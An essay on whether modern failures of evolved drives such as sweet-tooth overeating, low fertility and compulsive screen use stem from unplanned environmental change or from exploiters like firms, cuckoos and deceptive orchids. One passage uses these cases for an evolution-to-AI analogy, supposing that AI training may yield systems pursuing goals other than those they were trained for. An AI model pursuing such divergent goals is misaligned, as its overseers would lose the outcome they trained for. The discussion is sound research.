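# Novelty or exploitation: finding the causes of modern failures of evolved human motivations

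## Evolved drives, proxies and the two explanations for their failure

Hunger, sexual desire and the wish for other people's approval are motivations shaped by natural selection. Over many generations, people who felt them left more descendants than people who felt them weakly or not at all. None of them is a desire for descendants. A hungry person wants food, usually food with a particular taste, and doesn't think about whether eating it will help them have more descendants.

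In modern conditions, some of these motivations lead to results that seem to defeat their evolved function. People eat until they become ill, have too few children to replace themselves, and spend hours on screens when they meant to do something else. One explanation is that people's surroundings have changed in ways that nobody planned with these motivations in mind, such as food becoming cheap. The other is that firms and other parties look for whatever these motivations respond to and supply it for their own gain.

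### Proxies in place of fitness

Selection acts on results that can take years to appear. A forager eating a fruit could not sense whether it would help them raise more children, but they could taste its sweetness immediately. As long as sweet foods were on average worth eating, foragers who liked sweetness tended to raise more children than those who were indifferent to it, and the liking spread. A proxy, such as sweetness, is something that a drive responds to and that used to go along with survival or reproduction.

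LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* opens with a passage in which the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". The entry adds that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This does not happen because taste buds still respond to food in ways that suited an earlier food supply.

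Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the drive for sweetness as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. The rule helped where food was scarce, because sweetness marked rich sources of calories such as ripe fruit, and eating them immediately secured them before they were gone. The liking for sweetness appears too early in life for learning to explain all of it. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, most newborn mammals, including humans, respond to sweet tastes with positive facial expressions and sucking, and the usual explanation is that this draws them to breast milk.

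Sex works similarly. Conception is invisible when it happens and its consequences take months to show, so a drive could not have used conception itself as its cue. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) sets out what follows from one such hypothesis, that male sexual attraction tracks certain physical correlates of female fertility. If it is correct, ancestral men must have differed in how strongly those correlates attracted them, and the differences must have been heritable. Men with the stronger preference must have had more offspring because of it, and selection must then have built at least one psychological mechanism specifically to produce that preference. None of these steps requires anyone to want children. Sexual pleasure could serve as the proxy as long as sex regularly led to births, but contraception lets people have the pleasure without the births.

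### Mismatch and the supernormal stimulus

A proxy can fail when the conditions that made it reliable change. Evolutionary mismatch is harm or lost fitness that arises because a trait meets conditions unlike those in which selection shaped it. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) defines the term more narrowly, as a situation in which selection in the new environment no longer favors alleles (variants of a gene) that were adaptive in the old one. Mismatch occurs because environments can change faster than traits evolve. Adaptations typically take thousands of generations to evolve, but the industrial revolution began about 250 years ago, or roughly ten human generations.

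Yong and colleagues sort mismatches by where the old rule breaks down. Sometimes a cue becomes stronger or weaker than its ancestral version. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because the color, gloss and texture of the glass exaggerate those of a female. Sometimes an artificial cue replaces the natural one, as when moths circle a street lamp instead of orienting by the moon. Sometimes the cue and response are unchanged but the action now does damage, as when migrating thrushes fly into glass walls. Overeating sweets looks most like the beetle's case. Contraception is arguably closer to the thrush's, since desire and sex proceed normally and only the outcome has changed.

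The idea of the exaggerated cue comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behavior, and above all from the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) reviewed experiments showing that innate responses depend on only a few features of a situation. In one, experimenters placed model fish in more than 20 territories held by male sticklebacks. The males attacked models with a red belly much more intensely than models without one, and whether a model was otherwise shaped like a stickleback hardly mattered. Similarly, gulls and many other ground-nesting birds tried to incubate almost any rounded object, within very wide limits of size and color. Herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well and rejected only red ones, which they pecked.

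If a response depends on a few features, an object can exaggerate those features beyond anything found in nature. A supernormal stimulus is one that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett uses the best-known example in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). By her account, Tinbergen found in the 1930s that birds whose own eggs are small, pale blue and speckled with gray preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. The dummies were so large that the birds fell off them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010). A Macmillan biology textbook describes a goose that retrieves a soccer ball more vigorously than a normal egg. Selection probably favored a strong response to large eggs without setting an upper limit, because geese had no need to distinguish eggs from round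 objects as large as a soccer ball.

Exaggeration does not work on every feature. In the 1950s and 1960s, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs, including square and giant ones, and put them in place of real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that the gulls cared little about dots or color. They responded mainly to shape and size, and would do almost anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. The polka dots in the famous picture would therefore probably have made little difference to a gull. Anyone building a supernormal stimulus first has to test which features the response depends on.

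Tinbergen also warned that an animal's acceptance of a substitute proves little by itself, and this applies to people as much as to birds. External stimuli and internal motivation add together to produce a response, so a highly motivated animal will respond even to a poor dummy. Captive birds with a strong sex drive, for example, have tried to mate with corpses. To show that a substitute is supernormal, an experimenter has to show that it gets a stronger response than the natural object at a similar level of motivation.

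Barrett applied the concept to humans, who, unlike Tinbergen's birds, make the exaggerated objects themselves. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, television and pornography, and she blames such things for obesity and modern warfare. The extension is persuasive for food, where one can at least offer people candy and fruit and measure how much of each they eat. It is less persuasive for some of her other examples, such as atomic bombs, because it is hard to say which natural object a bomb exaggerates or how anyone would run the comparison that Tinbergen required.

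### Two explanations, often told as one

Neither concept specifies who or what produced the new condition. The beetle on its bottle and the person with a bag of candy both face a supernormal stimulus, and both are cases of mismatch. But nobody made the bottle to attract beetles, and the brewer gains nothing when one arrives. By contrast, the begging call of a cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest evolved through its effect on the warblers. The call resembles that of a whole brood of warbler chicks, and the foster parents bring as much food as they would for a brood. Cuckoos varied in how they called, and over generations those whose calls drew more food survived to breed, so the warblers' response shaped the call.

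Human cases divide along the same line. Suppose a man drinks two liters of cola a day and gets fat. On one account, plantations, refineries and farm policy made sugar cheap for reasons unrelated to its effect on his drive, the sweet-food rule kept operating, and he drank more than was good for him. This is unaimed novelty, a new condition that sets off or disables a drive although no process selected it for that effect. On the rival account, the cola company tried many formulas and slogans and kept those that sold the most, and it would have done so regardless of their effect on his health. The company is then an exploiter, another party or selection process that varies what it offers, keeps what draws a response, and gains whether or not the person benefits. The cuckoo shows that an exploiter need not plan or understand the drive.

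The two accounts imply different remedies. If cheap sugar caused nearly all the harm, closing the company's recipe laboratory and advertising department would leave the man about as fat as before. If the search for a more compelling drink caused it, equally cheap sugar in a kitchen cupboard would have been fairly harmless. Both accounts can be partly right. A further possibility is self-directed search, people's own effort to find or invent things that satisfy their drives. Barrett's remark that "we make our own" supernormal stimuli covers this as well as commercial search, since "we" includes both the grandmother who perfects a pudding for her family and the confectioner who tests recipes for profit. Contraception owes much to the same kind of effort as the grandmother's.

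Writers on mismatch seldom separate novelty from exploitation. Yong and colleagues say of the taste for sweetness that it motivated eating when food was scarce and "is hijacked today by companies mass-producing unhealthy foods". Ancient scarcity explains why the taste exists, but not how much of the present harm comes from the companies. The word "mass-producing" is also ambiguous, because the same factory may both make food cheap and tune it to be hard to resist. *Old Minds, New Marketplaces* (2022), a paper on food marketing, contrasts ancestral foraging with the modern food environment and then argues that marketing exploits outdated preferences for profit. Its claim about exploitation rests on a premise about changed conditions, and someone who accepted the premise could still think that marketing adds little to what abundance does alone.

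Some writers merge novelty and exploitation even within a single sentence. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes taste buds operating amid "cheap chocolate and constant bombardment by advertisements". *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* notes that producers have fine-tuned their chocolate recipes for maximal effect, but then attributes the eating of chocolate to opportunities in the present environment, as if the fine-tuning were just another feature of that environment. Others give only one of the two explanations. Manus attributes obesity to an overabundance of calorie-dense food and low physical activity, without mentioning sellers. None of this is an error if the aim is to explain why humans are vulnerable at all, but it is an error to treat such an explanation as evidence about which cause contributes most.

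Classifying a product's properties more finely is useful, but it does not show whether they result from novelty or exploitation. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (Oosterlinck and Segers, 2026) separates properties that act during eating, such as palatability and calories per gram, from those that act through the market, such as price, branding and availability. Properties of either kind can arise in either way. A high calorie count per gram may result from a manufacturer's experiments or simply from cheap fat. A low price may be a byproduct of better farming or a promotion that a retailer tested against five others.

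### The three cases and the order of work

Three failures come up again and again in this literature.

Obesity is an excess of body fat large enough to endanger health. *Old Minds, New Marketplaces* reports that almost half of the world's adults are overweight or obese. Suspected causes include plentiful calories and products that firms design to encourage overeating.

Fertility is low when women have, on average, fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to replace a population. Yong and colleagues note that developed countries have fallen below that level and several developing regions are following. The obvious novelty in this case is contraception, which people sought out for themselves.

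Compulsive media use is watching, scrolling or gaming that people find hard to stop even when it interferes with their sleep, work or social life. Barrett had television and video games in mind in 2010, but the category now also includes feeds that software selects for each user.

The same examples support the evolution-to-AI analogy. Evolution selected for fitness but produced humans who want other things, so AI training may also produce systems that want something other than what they were trained for. The lesson for AI depends on why the human drives failed. If changed conditions were enough to cause the failures, the examples illustrate the danger of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. If most of the damage required an exploiter, the examples are at least as informative about what happens to a system when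 others search for its weak points.

Dividing a failure between the two causes takes five steps, and the order matters because each step relies on the ones before it.

1. Fix the standard of failure. Low fertility is a plain failure by the standard of reproduction and may be none at all by the standard of what people want for their lives.
2. Identify any exploiter. This requires evidence that some party or process varied its offers and kept those that drew a response, which is more than evidence that somebody made money.
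3. Choose the comparison. The effect of advertising, for instance, depends on whether the imagined alternative is the same food without advertisements or a world in which the food is scarce.
4. Choose a study design that can estimate that comparison, and find out in which direction it is likely to mislead.
5. Apply the first four steps to each case separately, since a result for food does not carry over to births or to screens.

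## Deciding what counts as a failure

If a couple use contraception, have one child and are happy with that, their sexual desire has failed if the standard is reproduction, but not if it is their health or their own wishes. The first step is therefore to choose one standard and use it throughout.

### Fitness, health and considered preferences

Biologists usually judge a trait by reproductive fitness, which is roughly how many descendants its carriers leave on average compared with others, setting aside individual luck. In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, Bourrat and Griffiths give the example of two identical organisms, one of which is killed by a falling tree. The dead one has lower realized fitness, meaning its actual number of offspring. But both have the same expected fitness, the number they would have on average across the conditions their population meets, so the dead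 one's traits aren't to blame. Likewise, one childless person is no evidence that a drive has failed, but a population that stays below replacement is much better evidence.

A doctor would be more likely to judge failure by health, or wellbeing more broadly, than by fitness. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that appears only late in life, which may have almost no effect on fitness and still cause great suffering. Health and fitness can also conflict. According to Bourrat and Griffiths, the balance of fat, carbohydrate and protein that gives the longest life differs from the one that gives the most offspring. An appetite that selection tuned perfectly for reproduction would therefore not be the healthiest one.

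The remaining standard is the person's own considered preferences, meaning what they would choose if they reflected and knew the consequences. This can differ from what they choose in the moment. Lloyd and colleagues mention people who leave their credit card at home before going to a casino. These people expect that they will want to gamble more than they now think wise, and their precaution is fairly good evidence of what they prefer on reflection. But sellers can change considered preferences too. If years of advertising convince someone that a large daily soda is part of a good life, they won't regret drinking it, and by this standard the advertising did them no harm.

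The three cases score differently:

| Case | Reproductive fitness | Health or wellbeing | Considered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Unclear, since much of the disease comes late in life | Fails | Often fails, since many people try to eat less and can't |
| Low fertility | Fails | No failure in itself | Depends on whether people have the number of children they want |
| Compulsive media use | Probably a small loss | Fails where it costs sleep or exercise; effect on mood uncertain | Fails for the hours that people regret |

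Some of these entries are more certain than others. Time on a screen could take away from time spent finding a partner, so media use may reduce fitness more than it appears to. In *Two Different Mismatches*, Hoogland and Ploeger (2022) list exposure to social media among the modern habits associated with depression, but they caution that such correlations can't show whether the habits cause depression or depressed people take up the habits.

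### How philosophers define mismatch

Lloyd and colleagues define a mismatch as a case in which a trait (T) that evolved in one environment (E1) does harm in a different one (E2). Their clearest example is a group of aquatic insects that find water by the polarized light it reflects. The insects prefer solar panels to water and lay their eggs on the panels. Here T is the attraction to polarized light, E1 is the surface of ponds and E2 is the panels. Researchers confirmed the explanation by measuring the reflections and letting insects choose between surfaces. Adding white borders to the panels then made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

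Human cases are harder to fit into this form, partly because it is easy to pick the wrong trait. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, may hardly have existed among human ancestors, so it can't be the trait that evolved in E1. Lloyd and colleagues treat it as a result of older traits meeting modern conditions. The same reasoning applies to obesity. The evolved traits are the liking for sweet and fatty food and the tendency to store fat, which lead to obesity in E2.

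Bourrat and Griffiths define mismatch more generally, by comparing how well a biological unit, such as an organism, does in its actual environment and in a reference environment. If W measures how well the unit does, E1 is the reference environment and E2 is the actual one, there is a mismatch when W(E1) > W(E2). Any of the three standards could serve as W. But Bourrat and Griffiths argue that researchers in evolutionary medicine consistently use fitness, and that for mismatches on an evolutionary timescale, the reference environment is the set of past conditions to which selection adapted the organism.

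That practice makes sense because selection fitted organisms to their old conditions, so a change too fast for them to adapt to explains why they now do badly. Selection did not favor happiness as such, so anyone who uses wellbeing as the measure has to show separately that people were better off in E1. Misery alone is not a sign of mismatch, because, as Yong and colleagues point out, anxiety under threat and pain after a loss also occur under conditions typical of human evolution, as part of the mind's normal working.

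Two other philosophers have proposed definitions that Bourrat and Griffiths reject. Morris compares the actual environment with the best possible one. By that test, rainforests would be badly mismatched to the nitrogen-poor soils on which they evolved. Cofnas counts any change that stops a trait from producing the effect for which selection favored it, even if the change does no harm. A mouse in a house without cats, for example, has no use for its escape behavior but is better off. On Cofnas's definition, contraception would be a mismatch even if it harmed no one, because it stops sexual desire from leading to conception. Calling it a mismatch would therefore leave open whether there is any harm whose causes need explaining.

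### Three tests for a mismatch

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three criteria for testing a proposed mismatch:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one.
2. Some specific environmental variable that differs between the two accounts for it.
3. A molecular or physiological mechanism leads from the change in that variable to the condition.

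Heart disease fits the first two criteria well. People in subsistence societies, who live mainly by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming, have very little of it, and their risk rises only slightly with age. They also get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in postindustrial societies. People in industrialized populations who are about that active have similarly low rates of heart disease. Exercise also makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, which is part of a mechanism linking inactivity to heart disease.

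Lea and colleagues also want genetic evidence, ideally a gene variant that selection favored in the past and that does harm now. They know of only a handful of clear cases. Certain variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations. In African Americans, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease. A variant of the gene *CREBRF* found in Samoans shows signs of past selection and raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold. It also lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes 1.6-fold, so even under the health standard, whether it does harm depends on which condition one counts.

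The first criterion requires a comparison with ancestral conditions, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use today's subsistence societies instead. Lea and colleagues warn that these are not ancestral populations, because their cultures, ecologies and ways of life have kept changing. These societies also differ from industrial ones in sanitation, medical care and age structure, any of which can distort a comparison of disease rates. Lloyd and colleagues add that there is no single ancestral environment. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms share them, while some features of human digestion may reflect the diets of the last few thousand years.

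A partial remedy is to study a single population while its way of life changes, comparing people who have moved to town with relatives who have not. This removes many differences of ancestry and culture. But moving to town changes diet, exercise, infections and social life all at once, and probably also exposes people to cheap food and food advertising.

A condition can meet all three criteria without anyone having exploited anything. Inflammatory and autoimmune disorders became more common during the 20th century, and one explanation is that people now encounter fewer of the parasites and microbes that the immune system evolved with. No company gained by causing this. The case of the man from the previous section who drinks two liters of cola a day also meets the criteria, whether the company tested forty recipes or bottled the first one it tried. Obesity is more common where people live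 as he does, sugar is a specific variable that differs, and the mechanism is that people like sweetness and store surplus calories as fat.

Hoogland and Ploeger's list of modern causes of disease includes both commercial products, such as sugary drinks, cigarettes and social media, and lack of sunlight and exercise. The criteria could better separate these two kinds of cause if researchers chose a variable that reflects what sellers do to a product. They could compare people who drink a soft drink with a heavily tested recipe to people who drink an equally cheap and sugary one that nobody had tuned, instead of comparing places with and without sugar.

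### Is there a failure to explain?

Some writers argue that human drives have hardly failed by the standard of fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay from a debate about AI, Jacob Cannell (2023) measures fitness by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans exceed a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to separate drives from reproduction, there should be remains of species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped breeding, but there are none. People have also known forms of contraception for thousands of years, and the population has still grown. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, adds that most people still want children and that birth rates have been falling for only a relatively short time.

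One answer is that total numbers are the wrong measure. TekhneMakre, a commenter on Cannell's essay, imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than others, but each copy of which slightly lowers the whole species' fertility. The gene spreads until everyone has it, even if the species dwindles. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, even though it would have made the species more numerous. Selection among genes therefore favors those that increase their share of the population, largely regardless of their effect on its size. Cannell replies that humans do well on any reasonable measure. A whole species also can't do badly when measured by shares, because they always add up to one.

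It is better to compare the fitness people get with the fitness they could get if they were trying, as TekhneMakre suggests in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise a child avoid conceiving one. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate, some committing felonies, and notes that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. But an animal that leaves no offspring has usually lacked food, a mate or luck, whereas many childless people would have had children if they had tried.

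Population growth also doesn't show that every drive still works. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (2024) reports that women had five to seven children on average for much of human history, but infant deaths roughly canceled out the births. Populations later grew because more children survived. Parents' love for their children, also an evolved motivation, surely contributed to that and still serves fitness well. The growth is much weaker evidence that sexual desire still works, because it now leads to far fewer births.

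*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found no long-run fitness benefit from low fertility, because the richer children of small families did not go on to have more descendants. The social and economic advantage of small families lasted for up to four generations, but they had fewer long-term descendants, according to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012). *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviewed the wider research and also found no evidence of a later fitness benefit.

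The objection also fails if it appeals to people's wish for children. Nate Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, observes that parents would probably still love a child who somehow gave up their genome. On that view, children are a proxy for fitness, and people who want them can be satisfied with one or two, or with an adopted child.

If failure means falling short of the optimum, probably every animal fails. The modern case still counts as a failure because the gap has widened. People in rich countries could feed and raise more children than almost any of their ancestors could, yet they have fewer. Some of that shortfall may not come from drives, however. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025) reviews evidence that pollution, noise and chronic stress impair reproductive function. Any births lost in that way would result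 from industrial conditions without any drive having misfired.

### How the standard changes the later answer

Contraception is a leading candidate for the cause of low fertility if we judge failure by fitness, and a manufacturer that makes it more reliable and pleasant to use adds to the damage. If we judge by people's considered preferences instead, the failure is the gap between the number of children they want and the number they have, and the same manufacturer is helping its customers. Contraception is then a poor explanation for why a couple who want a second child don't have one, because they could stop using it tomorrow.

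The right standard for failure depends on what the answer is for. The evolution-to-AI analogy concerns whether selection produced creatures that pursue what it selected for, so the standard there is fitness. For a government considering a soda tax, the standard is health or preferences. An estimate made for one purpose can be badly wrong for the other, even when the facts are the same.

Suppose a woman watches videos for three hours every evening but, on reflection, would choose to watch for only two. Suppose she would watch for two and a half hours if the company had never tested which videos keep people watching. The testing then accounts for a sixth of her viewing. Judged by her own preferences, only the third hour is a failure, and the testing accounts for half of that hour.

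## Telling an exploiter from a change nobody aimed

Some products are hard to resist because a seller kept adjusting them until they were. Others are hard to resist by accident. The two can look and taste the same, so their appeal alone doesn't show which kind they are. One has to find out how they came to have it, and three questions help:

1. Does some process vary the stimulus?
2. Does the process keep variants according to the response they draw?
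3. Does the process, or the party behind it, gain whether or not the one who responds does?

If all three answers are yes, there is an exploiter. The term implies neither intent nor harm. A cuckoo chick qualifies without planning anything, and so does a bakery that tries out recipes and sells its customers' favorites, even if most customers are better off for buying the bread. Whether an exploiter does harm, and how much, is a separate question.

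### Traps that nobody set

The contrast is clearest in animals. Ecologists call the unaimed kind of failure an evolutionary trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines this as a situation in which a sudden change separates a cue from the outcome that used to go with it, and animals that still follow the cue survive or reproduce less well.

The beetles that court beer bottles are in such a trap. After finding several males on discarded bottles, the researchers Gwynne and Rentz set out four more bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and that six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed it. Breweries vary their bottles, so the answer to the first question is yes, but the answers to the other two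 are no. Almost everything people make varies, so variation alone is weak evidence of an exploiter.

Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, tried to explain when such traps occur. According to Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, they surveyed 445 studies and found that 86 percent of the severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. Nobody had intended to attract the animals. A stimulus can therefore be both supernormal and deadly by accident, so people's strong response to a modern food doesn't show that anyone designed the food to provoke it.

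Invasive species topped the survey's list of ways humans create traps. One North American wasp now prefers to lay its eggs in an imported ladybird, whose defenses can kill the eggs. Although the ladybird is alive and evolving, it gains nothing by attracting wasps, so, like the bottle, it is not an exploiter. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) applies the trap concept to invasive species in general.

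Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, distinguish three ways in which a trap can form. A change can make a bad option more attractive, as with the solar panels on which aquatic insects lay their eggs. It can make an attractive option worse without changing its appearance, as when endangered bark beetles lay eggs in piles of timber that later go to a mill. Or it can do both, as when logging creates abrupt forest edges, which appeal more to certain nesting birds and also to the mammals that raid their nests. Among human examples, a richer dessert resembles the first kind of trap, and sex with contraception resembles the second because contraception prevents conception without making sex less appealing.

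According to Robertson and colleagues, traps differ from mimicry and other deception because they have no sender. But people can turn a trap into deception by setting it on purpose. On three Galápagos islands, hunters killed about 99 percent of more than 230,000 feral goats but struggled to find the rest. Managers then put radio collars on captured females and released them, and these females joined the surviving goats and led the hunters to them. To lure the wariest males, managers sterilized some of these females and used hormones to bring them into heat. The males' attraction to females in heat had not changed, but people now chose the stimulus for the response it would draw, and the goats' deaths achieved their aim.

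### Orchids and cuckoos

Some orchids attract pollinators by imitating female insects. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* describes the flower of *Ophrys speculum*, which has a shiny blue patch like the wings of a certain female wasp and reddish hairs like those on her body. Males pollinate the flower when they try to mate with it. Scent is usually the most important part of the imitation. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro-pheromone mimicry?* reports that field tests with synthetic scents have confirmed this for a growing number of orchids, but these are still a tiny fraction of the hundreds known to use the strategy.

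For these orchids, the answer to all three questions is yes. Their flowers vary, flowers that attract more males produce more seed, and the plant benefits even though the male wastes his time.

However, the likeness may have begun by accident. In *Ophrys*, compounds called alkenes are often the key part of the false scent. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of them in 18 of 20 related species, most of which don't imitate insects, and concluded that orchids made alkenes before any *Ophrys* used them to deceive bees. Selection later worked on this existing resemblance. Products can have a similar history. A baker might dry crackers to stop them going stale, notice that the crispest batch sells best, and from then on adjust the drying to increase sales. At that point, the answer to the second question changes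 from no to yes.

A stimulus that selection shaped through one receiver's responses should work best on that receiver. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested cuckoo calls on barn swallows in northeastern China. Cuckoos there mainly use reed warblers as hosts, and earlier surveys had found cuckoo eggs or chicks in 62 of 373 warbler nests but in none of 349 swallow nests. Both swallow parents came less often when a speaker by the nest played the calls of warbler-reared cuckoo chicks than when it played swallow chick calls or nothing. The researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to make the swallows bring more food.

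This fits the idea that the calls are tuned to the usual hosts, but doesn't prove it. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow ones, although that can't explain why they did worse than silence. In an earlier experiment, cuckoo calls raised feeding by red-winged blackbirds. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* reports similar tuning in traits that deceive predators, which seem increasingly to match the senses of the particular predator. Such a match is useful evidence when no record of the selection exists. It can still mislead, because a match can arise without selection for it, as when a beer bottle happens to match a beetle's preferences rather well.

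An exploiter may also give something in return. *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours* describes two Australian orchids that deceive males of the same wasp species. One offers no reward, and the other has a little sugar on its lip. The plant's success depends on where the male stands, and the sugar might bring him into the right position to pollinate it by switching him from mating to feeding.

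Sometimes the receiver may even benefit. Biologists call a signal a sensory trap if it imitates something else and so elicits behavior out of context (Edwards and Yu 2007, *The roles of sensory traps*). Male fiddler crabs build small hoods of sand beside their burrows. Females run to a hood as they would to any object that offers cover from predators, whether or not they are looking for a mate. The male takes advantage of a response that evolved for safety, but the female gets a hiding place and an easier search for a mate. The third question is therefore about gain "whether or not" the other side benefits. If it were about whether the other side loses, one would need to know the harm before looking for the cause.

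### Four sources of human failure

Unlike beetles and wasps, people also go looking for things that satisfy their drives. A new stimulus can therefore come from four sources, which the liking for sweetness can illustrate.

The first two are unaimed novelty, such as the fall in the price of sugar, and self-directed search, such as the grandmother's work on her pudding. The grandmother varies the recipe and keeps the versions that please, so the answers to the first two questions are yes. But she eats the pudding too, and she doesn't gain if the family becomes ill.

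Unplanned selection can happen without anyone testing anything. Suppose a town has fifty bakeries whose recipes differ only because the bakers learned from different relatives. Customers prefer the sweeter buns, the other bakeries close, and new bakers copy the survivors. After twenty years the town's buns are much sweeter, though no baker set out to sweeten them. In deliberate design, by contrast, a company makes forty versions of a bun in a laboratory, measures which one people eat most of, and sells that one.

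Both the bakeries and the company can be exploiters, but the evidence for them differs. A company that designs its products may have test results and memos. The bakeries have none, so an investigator would have to compare the recipes of bakeries that closed with those of bakeries that stayed open. The remedies may also differ, since a rule against taste laboratories would stop the company but have no effect on the town's bakeries.

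Research on human traps doesn't always make these distinctions. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, extend the concept of evolutionary traps to people, with overconsumption of sugar as an example, and judge the harm by wellbeing as well as fitness. They suggest that researchers may have neglected the cues that keep people trapped because the field speaks of "traps" for other animals but "mismatch" for humans. They set three criteria for a trap on a global scale: it evolved from something initially adaptive, it harms or could harm wellbeing, and some mechanism makes it hard to escape. None of the criteria concerns who gains. That is reasonable for a survey of global risks, but a list of traps compiled this way can't show how many have exploiters.

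### Competition as a selector

*Phishing for Phools* (2015), by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, makes the best-known case that markets produce exploiters whether or not anyone is malicious. In the book, "phishing" means getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interest and not their own. Supermarket checkout lines tend to be about equally long because shoppers join any line that is clearly shorter. Opportunities for unusual profit disappear in the same way, because someone takes them. A weakness that a seller could profit from is one of these opportunities, so sooner or later someone will exploit it.

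One of Akerlof and Shiller's examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in places such as airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who hadn't planned to eat one. They think that if its founders had chosen another career, somebody else would eventually have sold something similar, because the weakness and the possible profit would still have been there. They describe such tastes as those of a monkey on the shopper's shoulder, which can differ from what is good for the shopper. This is close to the standard of considered preferences.

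The argument explains why sellers' good intentions don't reliably protect buyers. A seller who refuses to exploit a weakness may earn less and lose customers to one who exploits it. But the argument has limits, because sellers also compete to help people. Someone who knows about their own weakness may pay for a diet plan or an app that blocks other apps. Exploitation has the advantage mainly where the harm comes late or buyers can't trace it to the product. Laws, reputations and the cost of starting a business also keep sellers from taking some opportunities.

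More importantly, the argument doesn't show how much harm sellers cause. Competition will lead them to take a profitable opportunity whether it adds a spoonful of sugar to a bun or ruins the buyer's health. One can therefore accept everything Akerlof and Shiller say about sellers and still think sellers account for only a small part of obesity.

### Habits that spread without helping

Selection can also act on ideas and habits. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the modern theory of cultural evolution, argue in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) that a cultural variant (a belief, skill or habit that people learn from each other) can spread even if it lowers genetic fitness. Unlike genes, which pass from parents to children, habits also pass from teachers, friends, employers and celebrities. A habit that leads people to have fewer children can therefore still spread if enough of other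 people's children adopt it.

Suppose a certain habit helps people become teachers. People with the habit raise one child each and pass it on to three pupils, while people without it raise two children and influence one pupil. If children and pupils all copy what they are taught, each person with the habit passes it on to four others, while each person without it produces only three others who lack it. The habit becomes more common even though people who have it leave half as many children. A celibate priesthood is an extreme case, because all of its new members must come from other people's families.

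Richerson and Boyd argue that selection has not made people more resistant to such habits because testing every habit for oneself takes time and can be dangerous, while learning from others is easy and usually works well. A tendency to copy successful or respected people can therefore be favorable on average, even if people sometimes copy something that leaves them with fewer children. In the terms used so far, success and respect are proxies for knowing what to do.

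It is less obvious that a habit can be an exploiter. People alter habits, and the ones that others copy persist, so the first two answers can be yes. But a habit doesn't gain anything as a company or a cuckoo does. It only becomes more common. If that counts as gain, the third answer is yes whenever the habit spreads regardless of its effect on those who adopt it. Many habits don't spread that way. People often take up a new habit because they have thought about it and want the result, which is self-directed search aided by other people's example. To tell the two apart, one would have to find out whether the habit also spreads among people who would, by their own judgment, be better off without it. This distinction matters a great deal for small families, the theory's most discussed application.

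### The hypothesis about gut microbes

Gut microbes are another possible exploiter. Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014) propose in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* that these microbes influence what people want to eat. Different microbes grow best on different nutrients. A microbe that made its host crave the food it needs, or feel bad until the host ate it, would have an advantage over its competitors, even if the host became fat.

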